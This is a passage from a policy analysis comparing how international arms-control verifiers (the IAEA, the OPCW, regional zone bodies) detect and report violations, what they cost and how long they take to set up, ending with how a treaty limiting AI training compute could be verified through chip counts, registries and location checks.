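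France's case is the clearest evidence that a regional verifier may fail against a powerful member. France began producing nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the Council never set a limit on them and the agency never inspected them. The weapons were easy to detect because France announced its tests, but the other members didn't hold France to the rule, and no outside body had the authority to do so. France also did not ratify a convention on the legal rights of inspected firms, and without it the agency needed a company's consent to visit a private factory. The agency reported no forbidden weapons in West Germany, probably because there were none.

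The Latin American treaty originally had a more demanding procedure on paper. If a party suspected another of a violation and gave its reasons, OPANAL's Council had to arrange a special inspection immediately. The 1992 amendment ended this automatic right. Only the IAEA can now carry out special inspections, and the Council doesn't have to request one.

Argentina, Brazil and Chile wanted the amendment before they would bring the treaty fully into force, as all three did in 1994. They said they wanted to protect industrial secrets. Argentina and Brazil had also just agreed to inspections by both ABACC and the IAEA, so OPANAL's inspectors would have been a third set. The amendment shows that members can take powers away from their verifier, but it isn't good evidence that OPANAL was too lenient, because the governments were worried about what its inspectors might learn.

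No zone body is known to have requested a special inspection. A request that a government made in private and then withdrew might leave no public trace, but an inspection would be hard to hide. Few zone members have been suspected of violations. Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria, the best-known violators, did not belong to any zone, and Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme in 2003, before the African treaty took effect. The zone bodies have therefore never faced a case as serious as those that reached the IAEA's Board.

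Korea offers the closest comparison between inspection by neighbours and inspection by a global agency. In a joint declaration that took effect in February 1992, North and South Korea renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to inspect each other's sites. Both sides had to approve each site. A joint commission met repeatedly that year but failed to agree on the rules, and no inspection took place. IAEA inspectors arrived in May under North Korea's safeguards agreement, and within months their samples contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had produced. The two neighbours had strong reasons to check on each other, but the North could block the South's inspections.

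### Findings by global agencies

Global agencies have made several findings against their members. The cases differ greatly in who discovered the violation and what governments did about it.

| Case | Detection | Finding | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Iraq's nuclear programme** | Inspectors and intelligence services missed it until after the 1991 Gulf War | IAEA Board, July 1991 | The Security Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm |
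| **North Korea's plutonium** | IAEA samples in 1992, with help from American satellite images | IAEA Board, April 1993 | An appeal from the Security Council; UN sanctions only in 2006 |
| **Iran's hidden enrichment** | An exile group named secret sites in 2002, and the IAEA investigated | IAEA Board, September 2005 | Referral in February 2006 and sanctions that December |
| **Syria's suspected reactor** | Israel bombed it in 2007; the United States briefed the IAEA in 2008 | IAEA Board, June 2011 | Referral, but no action by the Security Council |
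| **Syria's chemical attacks** | UN and OPCW investigations from 2013 | OPCW investigators blamed Syrian forces in 2020 | Loss of voting rights in the OPCW from 2021 to 2026 |
| **Iran's undeclared material** | The IAEA found uranium traces at undeclared sites | IAEA Board, June 2025 | Disputed return of UN sanctions in September 2025; referral in September 2026 |

The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's weapons programme, and nothing suggests that its inspectors knew about the programme and kept quiet. But governments had designed the system to concentrate on declared material, and Findlay points out that the IAEA did not try to fulfil its whole mandate until Iraq exposed the gap. Members can keep a verifier from reporting violations by limiting where its inspectors look, even if they never suppress a report.

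In North Korea the IAEA detected the problem itself. In February 1993 its Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The only special inspection the IAEA has carried out was in Romania, at the government's invitation. Findlay believes that North Korea's refusal made the agency more reluctant to use this power. The agency didn't request a special inspection in Syria, although the government refused further access for about three years. The Director General can request one without a Board vote, so opposition from hostile members can't fully explain this caution. A Director General may also hesitate to make a demand that a state can reject with few consequences.

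Member governments' votes affect when a finding comes. By November 2003 the IAEA had reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years. The governments on its Board had the inspectors' report, but they waited until September 2005 to call this non-compliance, while Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate a settlement.

Friendly states may also get gentler treatment. South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and separated some plutonium in the 1980s. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. Critics called this a double standard. The small quantities and South Korea's cooperation were legitimate reasons for leniency, but without a fixed rule for such cases, outsiders can't tell how much its alliance with the United States helped.

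### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In the latest Iranian case, IAEA inspectors detected traces of old nuclear work and then spent years asking about them. According to an archive's summary of the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Director General reported on 31 May 2025 that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places. The agency linked these places to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

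The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, as Murphy (2025) reported in *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined soon afterwards. The Board needed a second resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, and did not pass it until 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

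These votes count against the strongest claim about global agencies, that they won't find against a country backed by a great power. Russia and China opposed both resolutions but couldn't block them, because no government has a veto on the IAEA's Board.

Russia and China do have a veto in the Security Council, where enforcement takes place. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility" for this reason. When the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, came to brief the Council on 27 October, Russia and China voted against the agenda but lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). They couldn't veto the agenda because the vote was procedural, but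 they could veto new sanctions.

UN sanctions on Iran had already returned a year earlier through a process that avoided the veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal's "snapback", old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council* records that several governments, including Russia and China, rejected them as legally invalid.

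A snapback makes enforcement depend less on a new political agreement, but it can't make governments carry out sanctions they consider void, and it doesn't settle whether a state has broken its obligations. Findlay adds that automatic penalties might make governments less willing to find a state guilty, because they would know the consequences in advance.

Iran also responded by restricting access. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. The arrangement stalled after the three European governments triggered the snapback, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*. In November the Board passed another resolution, urging Iran to cooperate, and Iran formally cancelled the Cairo arrangement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

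A year later the inspectors could work only at the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Among other things, the agency did not know what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

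The resolutions weren't the main cause of this loss of access. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 because of the bombing, and Iran has since cited its security as a reason to restrict access. Still, the case points to a dependence that the usual version of delegation theory leaves out. A verifier needs money and votes from its principals, but it also needs the accused state to let it into the sites. A Director General who expects a finding to end inspections has a reason to delay it, even if most members want to know the truth.

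Iran has also questioned Grossi's motives. In September 2026 it accused him of supplying arguments for war, and Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026) notes that he was a candidate for UN Secretary-General. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block a candidate for that post, so Grossi had reasons to please Moscow and Beijing as well as Washington, and his ambition doesn't clearly suggest a bias toward any one of them. Still, the agency's independence would be easier to defend if its head could not, while in office, seek a job that depends on those governments.

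### Syria and the unused challenge inspection

Russia, which was protecting Syria, used its veto in 2017 to end the mandate of a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed Syrian forces for several chemical attacks. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let its secretariat identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. By January 2026 its investigators had issued five reports on seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. They attributed attacks with sarin and chlorine to government forces, and the use of sulphur mustard to Islamic State.

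In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. No member had been punished this way before, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The penalty was mild for gassing civilians, but it was more than the Security Council imposed. The OPCW could act because no member can veto its decisions.

The OPCW's members were much more forgiving towards the great powers. The chemical treaty required the United States and Russia to destroy their declared stocks by April 2012, and both missed the deadline by years. In 2011 the members agreed that the two could continue under closer reporting, and did not call the delay non-compliance. Both governments had said they would be late, so nobody needed to detect the breach. Both were destroying weapons under inspection, so punishing them might have achieved little. But the decision fits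 the prediction that a global agency will be most careful with its most powerful members.

As far as is publicly known, no government has requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, which took effect in 1997. American officials publicly accused Iran and Sudan, among others, of keeping chemical weapons programmes, but did not ask the OPCW to inspect them. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples from the scene. The OPCW confirmed which chemical was involved, and Britain itself accused Russia.

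A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it, but no government has ever requested one. Only governments can make the request, so the OPCW's silence about hidden sites reflects their choices. A government may fear retaliation, or may not want to reveal how its intelligence service learned of a site. A request could also help the accused state, because inspectors who arrive at an empty building will have to report that they found nothing. The procedure may deter cheating without being used, but states are less likely to fear an inspection that nobody has requested in almost thirty years.

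### What silence proves

A verifier that never accuses anyone may be weak, or its members may all be keeping their promises. How much its silence tells outsiders depends on both its ability to detect cheating and its willingness to report it:

chance of silence if a state is cheating = 1 − (chance of detection × chance of a finding once detected)

Suppose outsiders think there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating. A good verifier has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation and a 90 per cent chance of then finding against the state. If the state cheats, the verifier will stay silent 28 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Assuming it never accuses an innocent state, its silence should lower the outsiders' estimate from 10 to about 3 per cent.

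Now suppose the inspectors are just as good, but their governments make a finding in only one in ten of the cases the inspectors detect. The verifier then stays silent 92 per cent of the time when a state cheats, and its silence lowers outsiders' estimate of the chance of cheating only to about 9 per cent. An honest verifier with a 10 per cent chance of detection gives almost the same result. The numbers are invented, but they show why counting accusations can't distinguish a verifier that protects its members from one that rarely detects cheating, or either of them from one whose members comply.

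Later disclosures can help show whether a verifier's finding against a member was right. In 2023, while Bashar al-Assad still ruled Syria, the OPCW said that the country's declaration could not be considered accurate and complete (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). Syria had declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy, and closing the case would have been convenient. After Assad fell, the new government let the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria then added a production facility and two storage facilities to its declaration.

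The OPCW's judgement was right, though its detection had been incomplete and it probably still doesn't know everything. Syria declared 26 sites, and information given to the OPCW suggests more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. By September 2026 the inspectors had resolved only seven of the 26 questions they raised about the declaration.

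To assess a verifier without waiting for a regime to fall, governments can look at whether it ever declines to give a state a clean report. The IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 179 states for 2025, but has refused to say that Iran diverted nothing. According to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, Grossi told the Security Council that satellite images showed no repairs at Iran's bombed sites, but that nothing replaces access. Outsiders have more reason to believe a verifier's clean reports when it also states the limits of its evidence.

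Small findings also help show whether a verifier is independent. Measurements are never perfect and operators make mistakes, so an inspectorate that checks hundreds of plants should regularly report discrepancies. Euratom's action over Sellafield is therefore better evidence of independence than a spotless record would be. Zone bodies inspect too little for this test, but they could publish how many times a year members raise a doubt, ask for an explanation or discuss an inspection, without naming the states involved. If the number is always zero, outsiders will still have to find out whether members have no doubts or are not voicing them.

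It also helps to compare how a verifier treats friends and rivals that have done similar things. South Korea and Iran are an imperfect pair because their programmes differed so much in scale and openness. Such comparisons would be easier if rules specified in advance how much undeclared material, or how long a refusal of access, required a report to the governing body. Governments could still vote for their friends, but they would have to do it openly.

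The most direct check on regional inspectors is a second verifier with its own access. If it finds a violation that they did not report, governments can compare the two sets of samples and reports. If the regional inspectors saw the same evidence, they were unwilling to report it. If they never reached the site or lacked the equipment to measure the material, they could not have detected the violation, and more staff or wider access might solve the problem.

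## Cost, time to set up, and coverage

A second verifier costs money, and a new one can take years to send out its first inspector. The IAEA's budget figures in the table come from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), and the OPCW's come from the two-year budget it adopted in November 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The test-ban organisation's budget and staff figures are approximate. Dashes mark figures that are hard to find in public documents or that don't exist as a separate total.

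| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Inspections a year | States | Signature to entry into force | Signature to first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IAEA safeguards** | €171.4 million (2026) | 848 (2023) | Over 3,150 (2024) | 191 with agreements in force (2025) | 9 months | About 6 years |
| **OPCW** | €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million for verification (2026) | About 500 | 210 at industrial sites (planned for 2026) | 193 | 4 years 3 months | 4 years 5 months |
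| **CTBTO** (Preparatory Commission) | About US$130 million | About 300 | None until the treaty is in force | 187 signatories | Not in force after 30 years | None yet |
| **Euratom safeguards** | — | — | About 1,200 (mid-2010s) | 27 | 9 months | About 3 years |
| **ABACC** | — | 12 in the Secretariat, 100 part-time inspectors | 112, plus 61 design checks (2024) | 2 | 5 months | About a year |
| **OPANAL** | — | Small secretariat | None of its own | 33 | 2 years 2 months | None |
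| **AFCONE** | — | Small secretariat | None of its own | More than 40 | 13 years 3 months | None |

The European Commission pays Euratom's inspectors, so the full cost of Euratom's safeguards is hard to separate from the cost of running the Commission.

Both global agencies with inspectors are working under frozen budgets. The IAEA proposed raising its budget by 3.8 per cent a year to keep up with prices, but its members agreed only to the same sum as in 2025. That leaves verification alone about €6.5 million short in 2026, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is at a record level and still growing. At the OPCW, inspections of industrial sites have fallen. The Indian delegation noted in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) that inspectors made 241 a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, and urged the agency to return to that number in 2027.

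### What one inspection costs

The simplest way to compare two inspectorates is to divide what each spends on verification by the number of its inspections. In 2023, according to the IAEA, its safeguards work had €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million in extra contributions, and its staff carried out 3,136 verifications in the field. The OPCW's planned figures for 2026 give the other half of the comparison:

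IAEA: €190 million ÷ 3,136 = about €61,000 per verification

OPCW: €33.2 million ÷ 210 = about €158,000 per inspection

The two sums cover different work, which could explain most of why an OPCW inspection looks more than two and a half times as expensive as an IAEA one. The OPCW's verification money also pays for work at chemical weapons sites, which isn't counted in the 210 industrial inspections. The IAEA's total covers a great deal of work between visits. In 2023 the agency maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, verified 26,000 seals, received data remotely from 165 facilities, bought 1,768 satellite images and collected 1,165 samples for laboratories to analyse.

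Remote monitoring makes cost per inspection a poor measure of efficiency. If the IAEA replaced a hundred inspections with remote monitoring that worked just as well, its total costs might fall, but its cost per inspection would probably rise. The test-ban organisation, the extreme case, spends well over US$100 million a year and has never inspected the site of a suspected test, but its monitoring stations operate day and night.

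The two figures also cover different overheads. The OPCW figure of about €395,000 per inspection is its whole budget divided by 210, so it includes administration and help for member states. The IAEA figure of €61,000 leaves out most of the agency's administration, which is in a separate programme that costs €94.6 million a year.

These are also averages, and an extra inspection can cost much less. The OPCW plans 31 more industrial inspections in 2027 than in 2026, and its verification budget rises by about €963,000, or roughly €31,000 for each additional inspection. Other spending in that budget may change too, so this isn't the exact cost of an extra inspection. The 2027 figures are provisional, and CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision on a new draft in October 2026. The low figure still makes sense, because the OPCW has to pay for its laboratory,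 training and offices whether its inspectors make 210 visits or 241.

ABACC and the IAEA are easier to compare by working time than by money. ABACC's inspectors spent 543 days on 173 inspections and design checks in 2024, or about three days each. The IAEA's staff spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or between four and five days per verification. The IAEA's count includes travel and rest, which take longer when inspectors fly from Vienna. Its work also includes searching for undeclared activity, which ABACC has no authority to do.

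### Is regional verification cheap?

The zone bodies are cheap because they don't inspect. OPANAL and AFCONE need only an office, a few officials and money for meetings, and Central Asia's governments run their zone without an office. The IAEA pays for the inspectors, cameras and laboratories that check the zones' nuclear material. OPANAL's costs are therefore not comparable with those of the OPCW, which employs its own inspectors.

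By a rough calculation, a zone body that did the work itself might need about €10 million a year. The IAEA had 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations to check in 2023, so its €190 million came to about €139,000 for each. The estimate applies that average to about 75 facilities, the number ABACC covers. The true figure could be lower, since ABACC borrows its inspectors from the nuclear industry and doesn't have to employ them all year. It could also be higher, because a small agency would spread the cost of its laboratories and equipment over fewer sites.

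Carlson accepts that a regional inspectorate would cost its members more, but he favours one in the Middle East because he expects it to build trust. That trust may justify the extra expense.

Supporters of the zones have a good case that delegating verification to the IAEA adds little to what governments already spend. Nearly all zone members must already accept IAEA safeguards under the NPT, so a zone treaty that relies on the same inspections costs the agency almost nothing extra. That saving disappears when a treaty requires new kinds of verification. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of applying Iran's Additional Protocol and verifying its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million had to come from voluntary contributions. This covered only one country, where the agency already had inspectors.

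Permanent inspectors also cost money after they retire. The IAEA pays for its former officials' health insurance out of each year's budget and has set nothing aside for future bills, which it valued at €409 million at the end of 2023. That is more than twice what it spends on verification in a year. Its auditors have urged it since 2013 to consider a long-term plan to fund these bills. If the founders of a new agency want career inspectors because they are harder for governments to influence, they should budget for this cost from the start.

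### When governments pay late

A verifier can't count on its approved budget until governments pay their contributions. In a statement on the IAEA's accounts for 2025, the EU complained of an unprecedented rise in unpaid contributions, to €124.2 million, or nearly a third of what members owed for the year. It warned of a serious risk that the agency would run short of cash. The unpaid amount equals almost three-quarters of the agency's yearly verification budget. The shortage is spread across other programmes too, but salaries take up 74 per cent of the agency's operating budget, and it can't easily cut those for a few months.

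Late payments can cause almost as much trouble as missing ones, because inspectors can cancel visits for lack of cash in a year whose accounts later show a surplus. The OPCW asks its members to pay within 30 days of receiving the bill, but 32 were in arrears when it adopted its latest budget. It covers the shortfall from a reserve that it tries to keep at €8 million to €9 million. Payments that arrive too late in the year to be spent go into a cash surplus, which was €3.4 million for 2023, including some other income and unspent commitments.

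A global agency has many contributors, so it can usually survive a default by a small one. Losing a large one is much more serious, and the United States is responsible for about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. A regional agency can be even more exposed. Argentina and Brazil fund ABACC equally, so if either stopped paying, ABACC would lose half its income. The loss would come at the worst time if a dispute over an inspection had caused it.

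One advantage of delegating inspections to the IAEA is that they would continue even if unpaid contributions threatened a zone body's secretariat. But all five zones depend on the IAEA, so a cash crisis there would affect them all at once.

Voluntary contributions help, but they give donors more say over what inspectors do. The IAEA's 2026 budget lists €40.2 million of verification work that will go ahead only if governments offer extra money. In August 2025, the agency had enough pledged money to monitor the Iranian deal until the end of January 2026. A treaty's founders can reduce these risks by requiring a larger reserve and charging members automatically for basic inspections. The chemical treaty also takes away a member's vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions, though the 32 debtors show that this threat doesn't always work.

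### Use, select, change or create

The political scientists Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal, who studied the institutions behind international trade, describe four options for governments with a new problem. They can use the institution they already have, select another, change an existing one, or create a new one. In their theory, governments begin with what is familiar, accept it if it works well enough, and look further only if it doesn't. Creation usually comes last because it costs the most and its results are the hardest to predict.

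Arms control has examples of all four. The zone treaties use the IAEA's inspections. The parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons could select the IAEA or another existing body to verify disarmament. Governments changed the IAEA's powers with the Additional Protocol, and they created the OPCW because nobody else was inspecting chemical plants. Governments can also combine the options, as African governments did when they created AFCONE to handle complaints and used the IAEA for inspections.

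Using an existing organisation saves time, but its members may want it to do something else. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that the IAEA concentrates on safeguards at the expense of helping countries use nuclear technology, and claimed that safeguards take up most of its regular budget. The budget gives verification 39 per cent of regular operating spending, which is the largest share of any programme but well under half. Still, the complaint fits Shea's warning that new verification work would have to compete with the agency's other programmes.

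Creating an agency is worthwhile if it will do the job much better and governments will need it for a long time. Suppose they value a year of verification by an existing agency at 7 points and a year by a purpose-built one at 10. The existing agency can start after one year, and the new one after five. Over ten years, the existing agency is the better choice:

Existing agency: 9 years × 7 = 63 points

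New agency: 5 years × 10 = 50 points

Over twenty years the new agency scores higher, with 150 points to the existing agency's 133, and the two break even after a little more than fourteen years. These numbers are invented and leave out financial cost, which would make the break-even point later. If the existing agency could do the work for the four years until the new one was ready, the new one would score higher even over ten years. But governments might then lose interest in finishing the new agency, or the existing one might be reluctant to hand over its staff and records.

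### Why some verifiers start sooner

ABACC started work faster than any of the other inspectorates, in 1992, the year after Argentina and Brazil signed their agreement. Only two governments had to ratify it, and each wanted to see inside the other's plants. They could also draw inspectors from their own nuclear industries instead of training people from scratch.

AFCONE had none of these advantages. African governments signed their treaty in April 1996, but it needed 28 ratifications and took effect only in July 2009. AFCONE had no secretariat until 2015, nineteen years after the signing. The delay did less damage than it might have, because the IAEA was already inspecting in Africa under the NPT and South Africa had already given up its weapons. But these facts probably also made it seem less urgent for governments to ratify the treaty and set up their own institution.

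So a verifier isn't quick to set up just because it is regional. Setup time seems to depend more on how many governments must ratify and how badly they want the information. Two cases can't prove this, but the global treaties fit the same pattern.

The chemical weapons treaty could enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it. That took more than four years, and a preparatory commission used the time to recruit and train inspectors. They began inspections in June 1997, within weeks of the treaty taking effect.

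The test-ban treaty sets a much harder condition, because all 44 of the states it names as having nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s must ratify it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Negotiators understandably wanted every country capable of testing to be bound at the same time, but they gave each one the power to keep the treaty out of force. Negotiators of a treaty on AI training would face a similar choice, because a few countries hold most of the advanced chips.

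The test-ban organisation has nevertheless built most of its monitoring network, with money from the states that signed the treaty. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. Part of a verification system can therefore work for decades without a treaty in force, as long as governments are willing to pay. But until the treaty is in force, the organisation has no Executive Council to vote on an inspection, so it can gather information but has no authority to settle a dispute.

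Latin American governments kept late ratifiers from delaying their treaty by letting each state waive its demanding conditions for full entry into force and be bound immediately. The treaty took effect in 1969 among the states that had done so, and others joined over the following decades. This approach works well when states gain from acting before their neighbours, but it would work less well for a limit on a weapon that no government wants to give up while its rival keeps it.

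### States, sites and activities

A verifier may cover less than its long list of members suggests. By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Madden's *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* gives 192. Only 138 of the 191 had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the agency requires both to draw its broader conclusion about all of a state's nuclear material. According to an EU statement to the IAEA's Board, the agency reached that conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63.

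The total number of states with any kind of conclusion was 189 for 2023, fell to 175 for 2024, according to the IAEA, and rose to 179 for 2025. It probably fell because the agency stopped giving conclusions to states that still use the 1974 version of the small quantities protocol, which spares them even an initial report on their nuclear material. Thirteen states still had that version in June 2025. The lower total better reflects what the agency can verify, since it had little evidence for its earlier conclusions about such states.

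In 2024 the IAEA carried out about 3,150 verifications at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two for each. Inspectors put the most effort into the quickest routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, and into those that involve plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Staff first work out the possible routes, including the use of a hidden plant, and estimate how long each would take. A route that would take two years or less counts as near term, and one of five years or more as long term. Specialists from member governments helped staff define a model hidden plant so that they use the same assumptions for different countries.

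By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all with an Additional Protocol and a broader conclusion. In almost all of them, the expected number of visits a year stayed the same or fell. This is a sensible way to use a frozen budget, but if the IAEA misjudged how quickly a state could build a hidden plant, it would send inspectors to the wrong places. The method also needs the state's cooperation. Iran kept inspectors out of most sites. It also had not produced the reports that the IAEA requested on the facilities affected by the bombing, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with three allies.

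The range of activities a treaty covers can matter more than the number of sites. The Pacific and African zone treaties ban the stationing of foreign warheads, but they let each member decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft that may be carrying nuclear weapons. The OPCW inspects declared chemical plants, but not a university laboratory that handles amounts below the treaty's thresholds. Even a verifier that does its job perfectly may therefore be unable to check an activity that worries its members.

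Regional verifiers also have the problem of deciding where the region ends. Carlson discusses a Middle East zone of 24 states and a smaller alternative of 14. The smaller one would largely avoid overlap with the African zone, but it would leave out Algeria, Libya and Morocco, which have nuclear programmes. Neither includes Turkey, although several governments in the region would want to know what it was doing. Turkey is generally understood not to want binding commitments there, and as a NATO member it hosts American nuclear weapons.

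### Reaching the nuclear-armed states

The zone treaties bind states that have no nuclear weapons. To involve the five recognised nuclear powers, negotiators add protocols, which are separate agreements for outsiders to sign. In the main protocol, a nuclear power promises not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against members of the zone, and not to help anyone break the treaty. The Pacific treaty also has a protocol against nuclear testing, and several zones have a protocol for outside states that govern territory in the region.

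All five nuclear powers have ratified the main protocol to the Latin American treaty. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocols for the Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. The other four have ratified all three. None of the five has signed the Southeast Asian protocol. Some of the powers have also attached statements reserving a right to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, so even a ratified protocol may bind them less than its text suggests.

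The protocols also don't give a zone body any right to inspect a nuclear power's ships, aircraft or arsenals. OPANAL can protest if it believes that a nuclear power has broken its promise, but it has no agreed procedure for demanding access. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel cannot join the protocols, which are open only to the five recognised powers and to states with territory in the zones.

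A global agency can cover more countries than a regional one. The OPCW's inspectors have worked in the United States, Russia and China under the same treaty as everywhere else, and they watched the destruction of the two largest declared stocks of chemical weapons. No regional body has had comparable access to a great power outside its own membership. But the OPCW does not cover some of the countries its members would most like to inspect. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but has never ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed.

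## What a verifier of limits on AI training would have to check

A treaty might require developers to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in advance and let inspectors check it. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above that same threshold, until the government revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵, above which a developer must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that rules like these rely on developers' own figures, and that no government has built an independent way to check those figures.

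*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into checking the computing that a country declares and checking that it has declared everything, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. An inspectorate would have to find out where the chips are, whether a declared training run used the stated amount of compute, whether there are undeclared data centres, and whether a developer split a large run into smaller ones or moved part of it abroad.

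### From chips to operations

The size of a training run follows from a simple multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers often used in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts the Colossus 1 data centre at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. If its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak for 30 days, the sum would be:

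100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 = about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

Colossus 1 would therefore cross the 10²⁶ threshold after about 29 days. The next table shows how long data centres of other sizes would take, also at 40 per cent utilisation. Its last row uses the capacity that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected for Colossus 2 in 2026.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁷ |
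|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| **10,000** | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| **100,000** | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| **1,400,000** | 5 hours | 2 days | 21 days |

The largest data centres could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations before inspectors arrived. The test-ban treaty allows six days to get a team to a suspected site, but Colossus 2 would need only about two days for such a run. Advance declarations and monitoring equipment that stays on site therefore matter more at AI data centres than at chemical plants.

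The treaty would also have to define an operation. Nvidia's older A100 chip can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. A rule that counted only floating-point operations would miss the integer operations, which is presumably why the American order covered both.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes a second way to measure the computation in a training run, based on the model instead of the hardware. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is six operations multiplied by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of text it trains on). A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the hardware records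 showed half that, inspectors would want an explanation. Comparing the two figures is a useful check, much like comparing a nuclear fuel plant's accounts with the drums it holds, but both sets of records come from the developer.

### Locating the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judges that governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none were removed. A registry could also track each new chip from the factory to the data centre, which is practical because very few companies make them.

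Chips already sold would be harder for the registry to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large facilities it had identified housed only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were in one place and each as fast as an H100, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month.

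Most leading developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI, so a registry of chip owners would not show who uses the chips. It would also need the names of the cloud companies' customers.

Smuggling makes the gap worse, because a registry based on legal sales would miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. One sign of this is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Comparing customs data from both countries could help inspectors find the smuggling routes.

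Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay in its reply would show the maximum distance it could be from each server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer from the declared address, so Scher and Thiergart think this method needs chips that are better protected against tampering.

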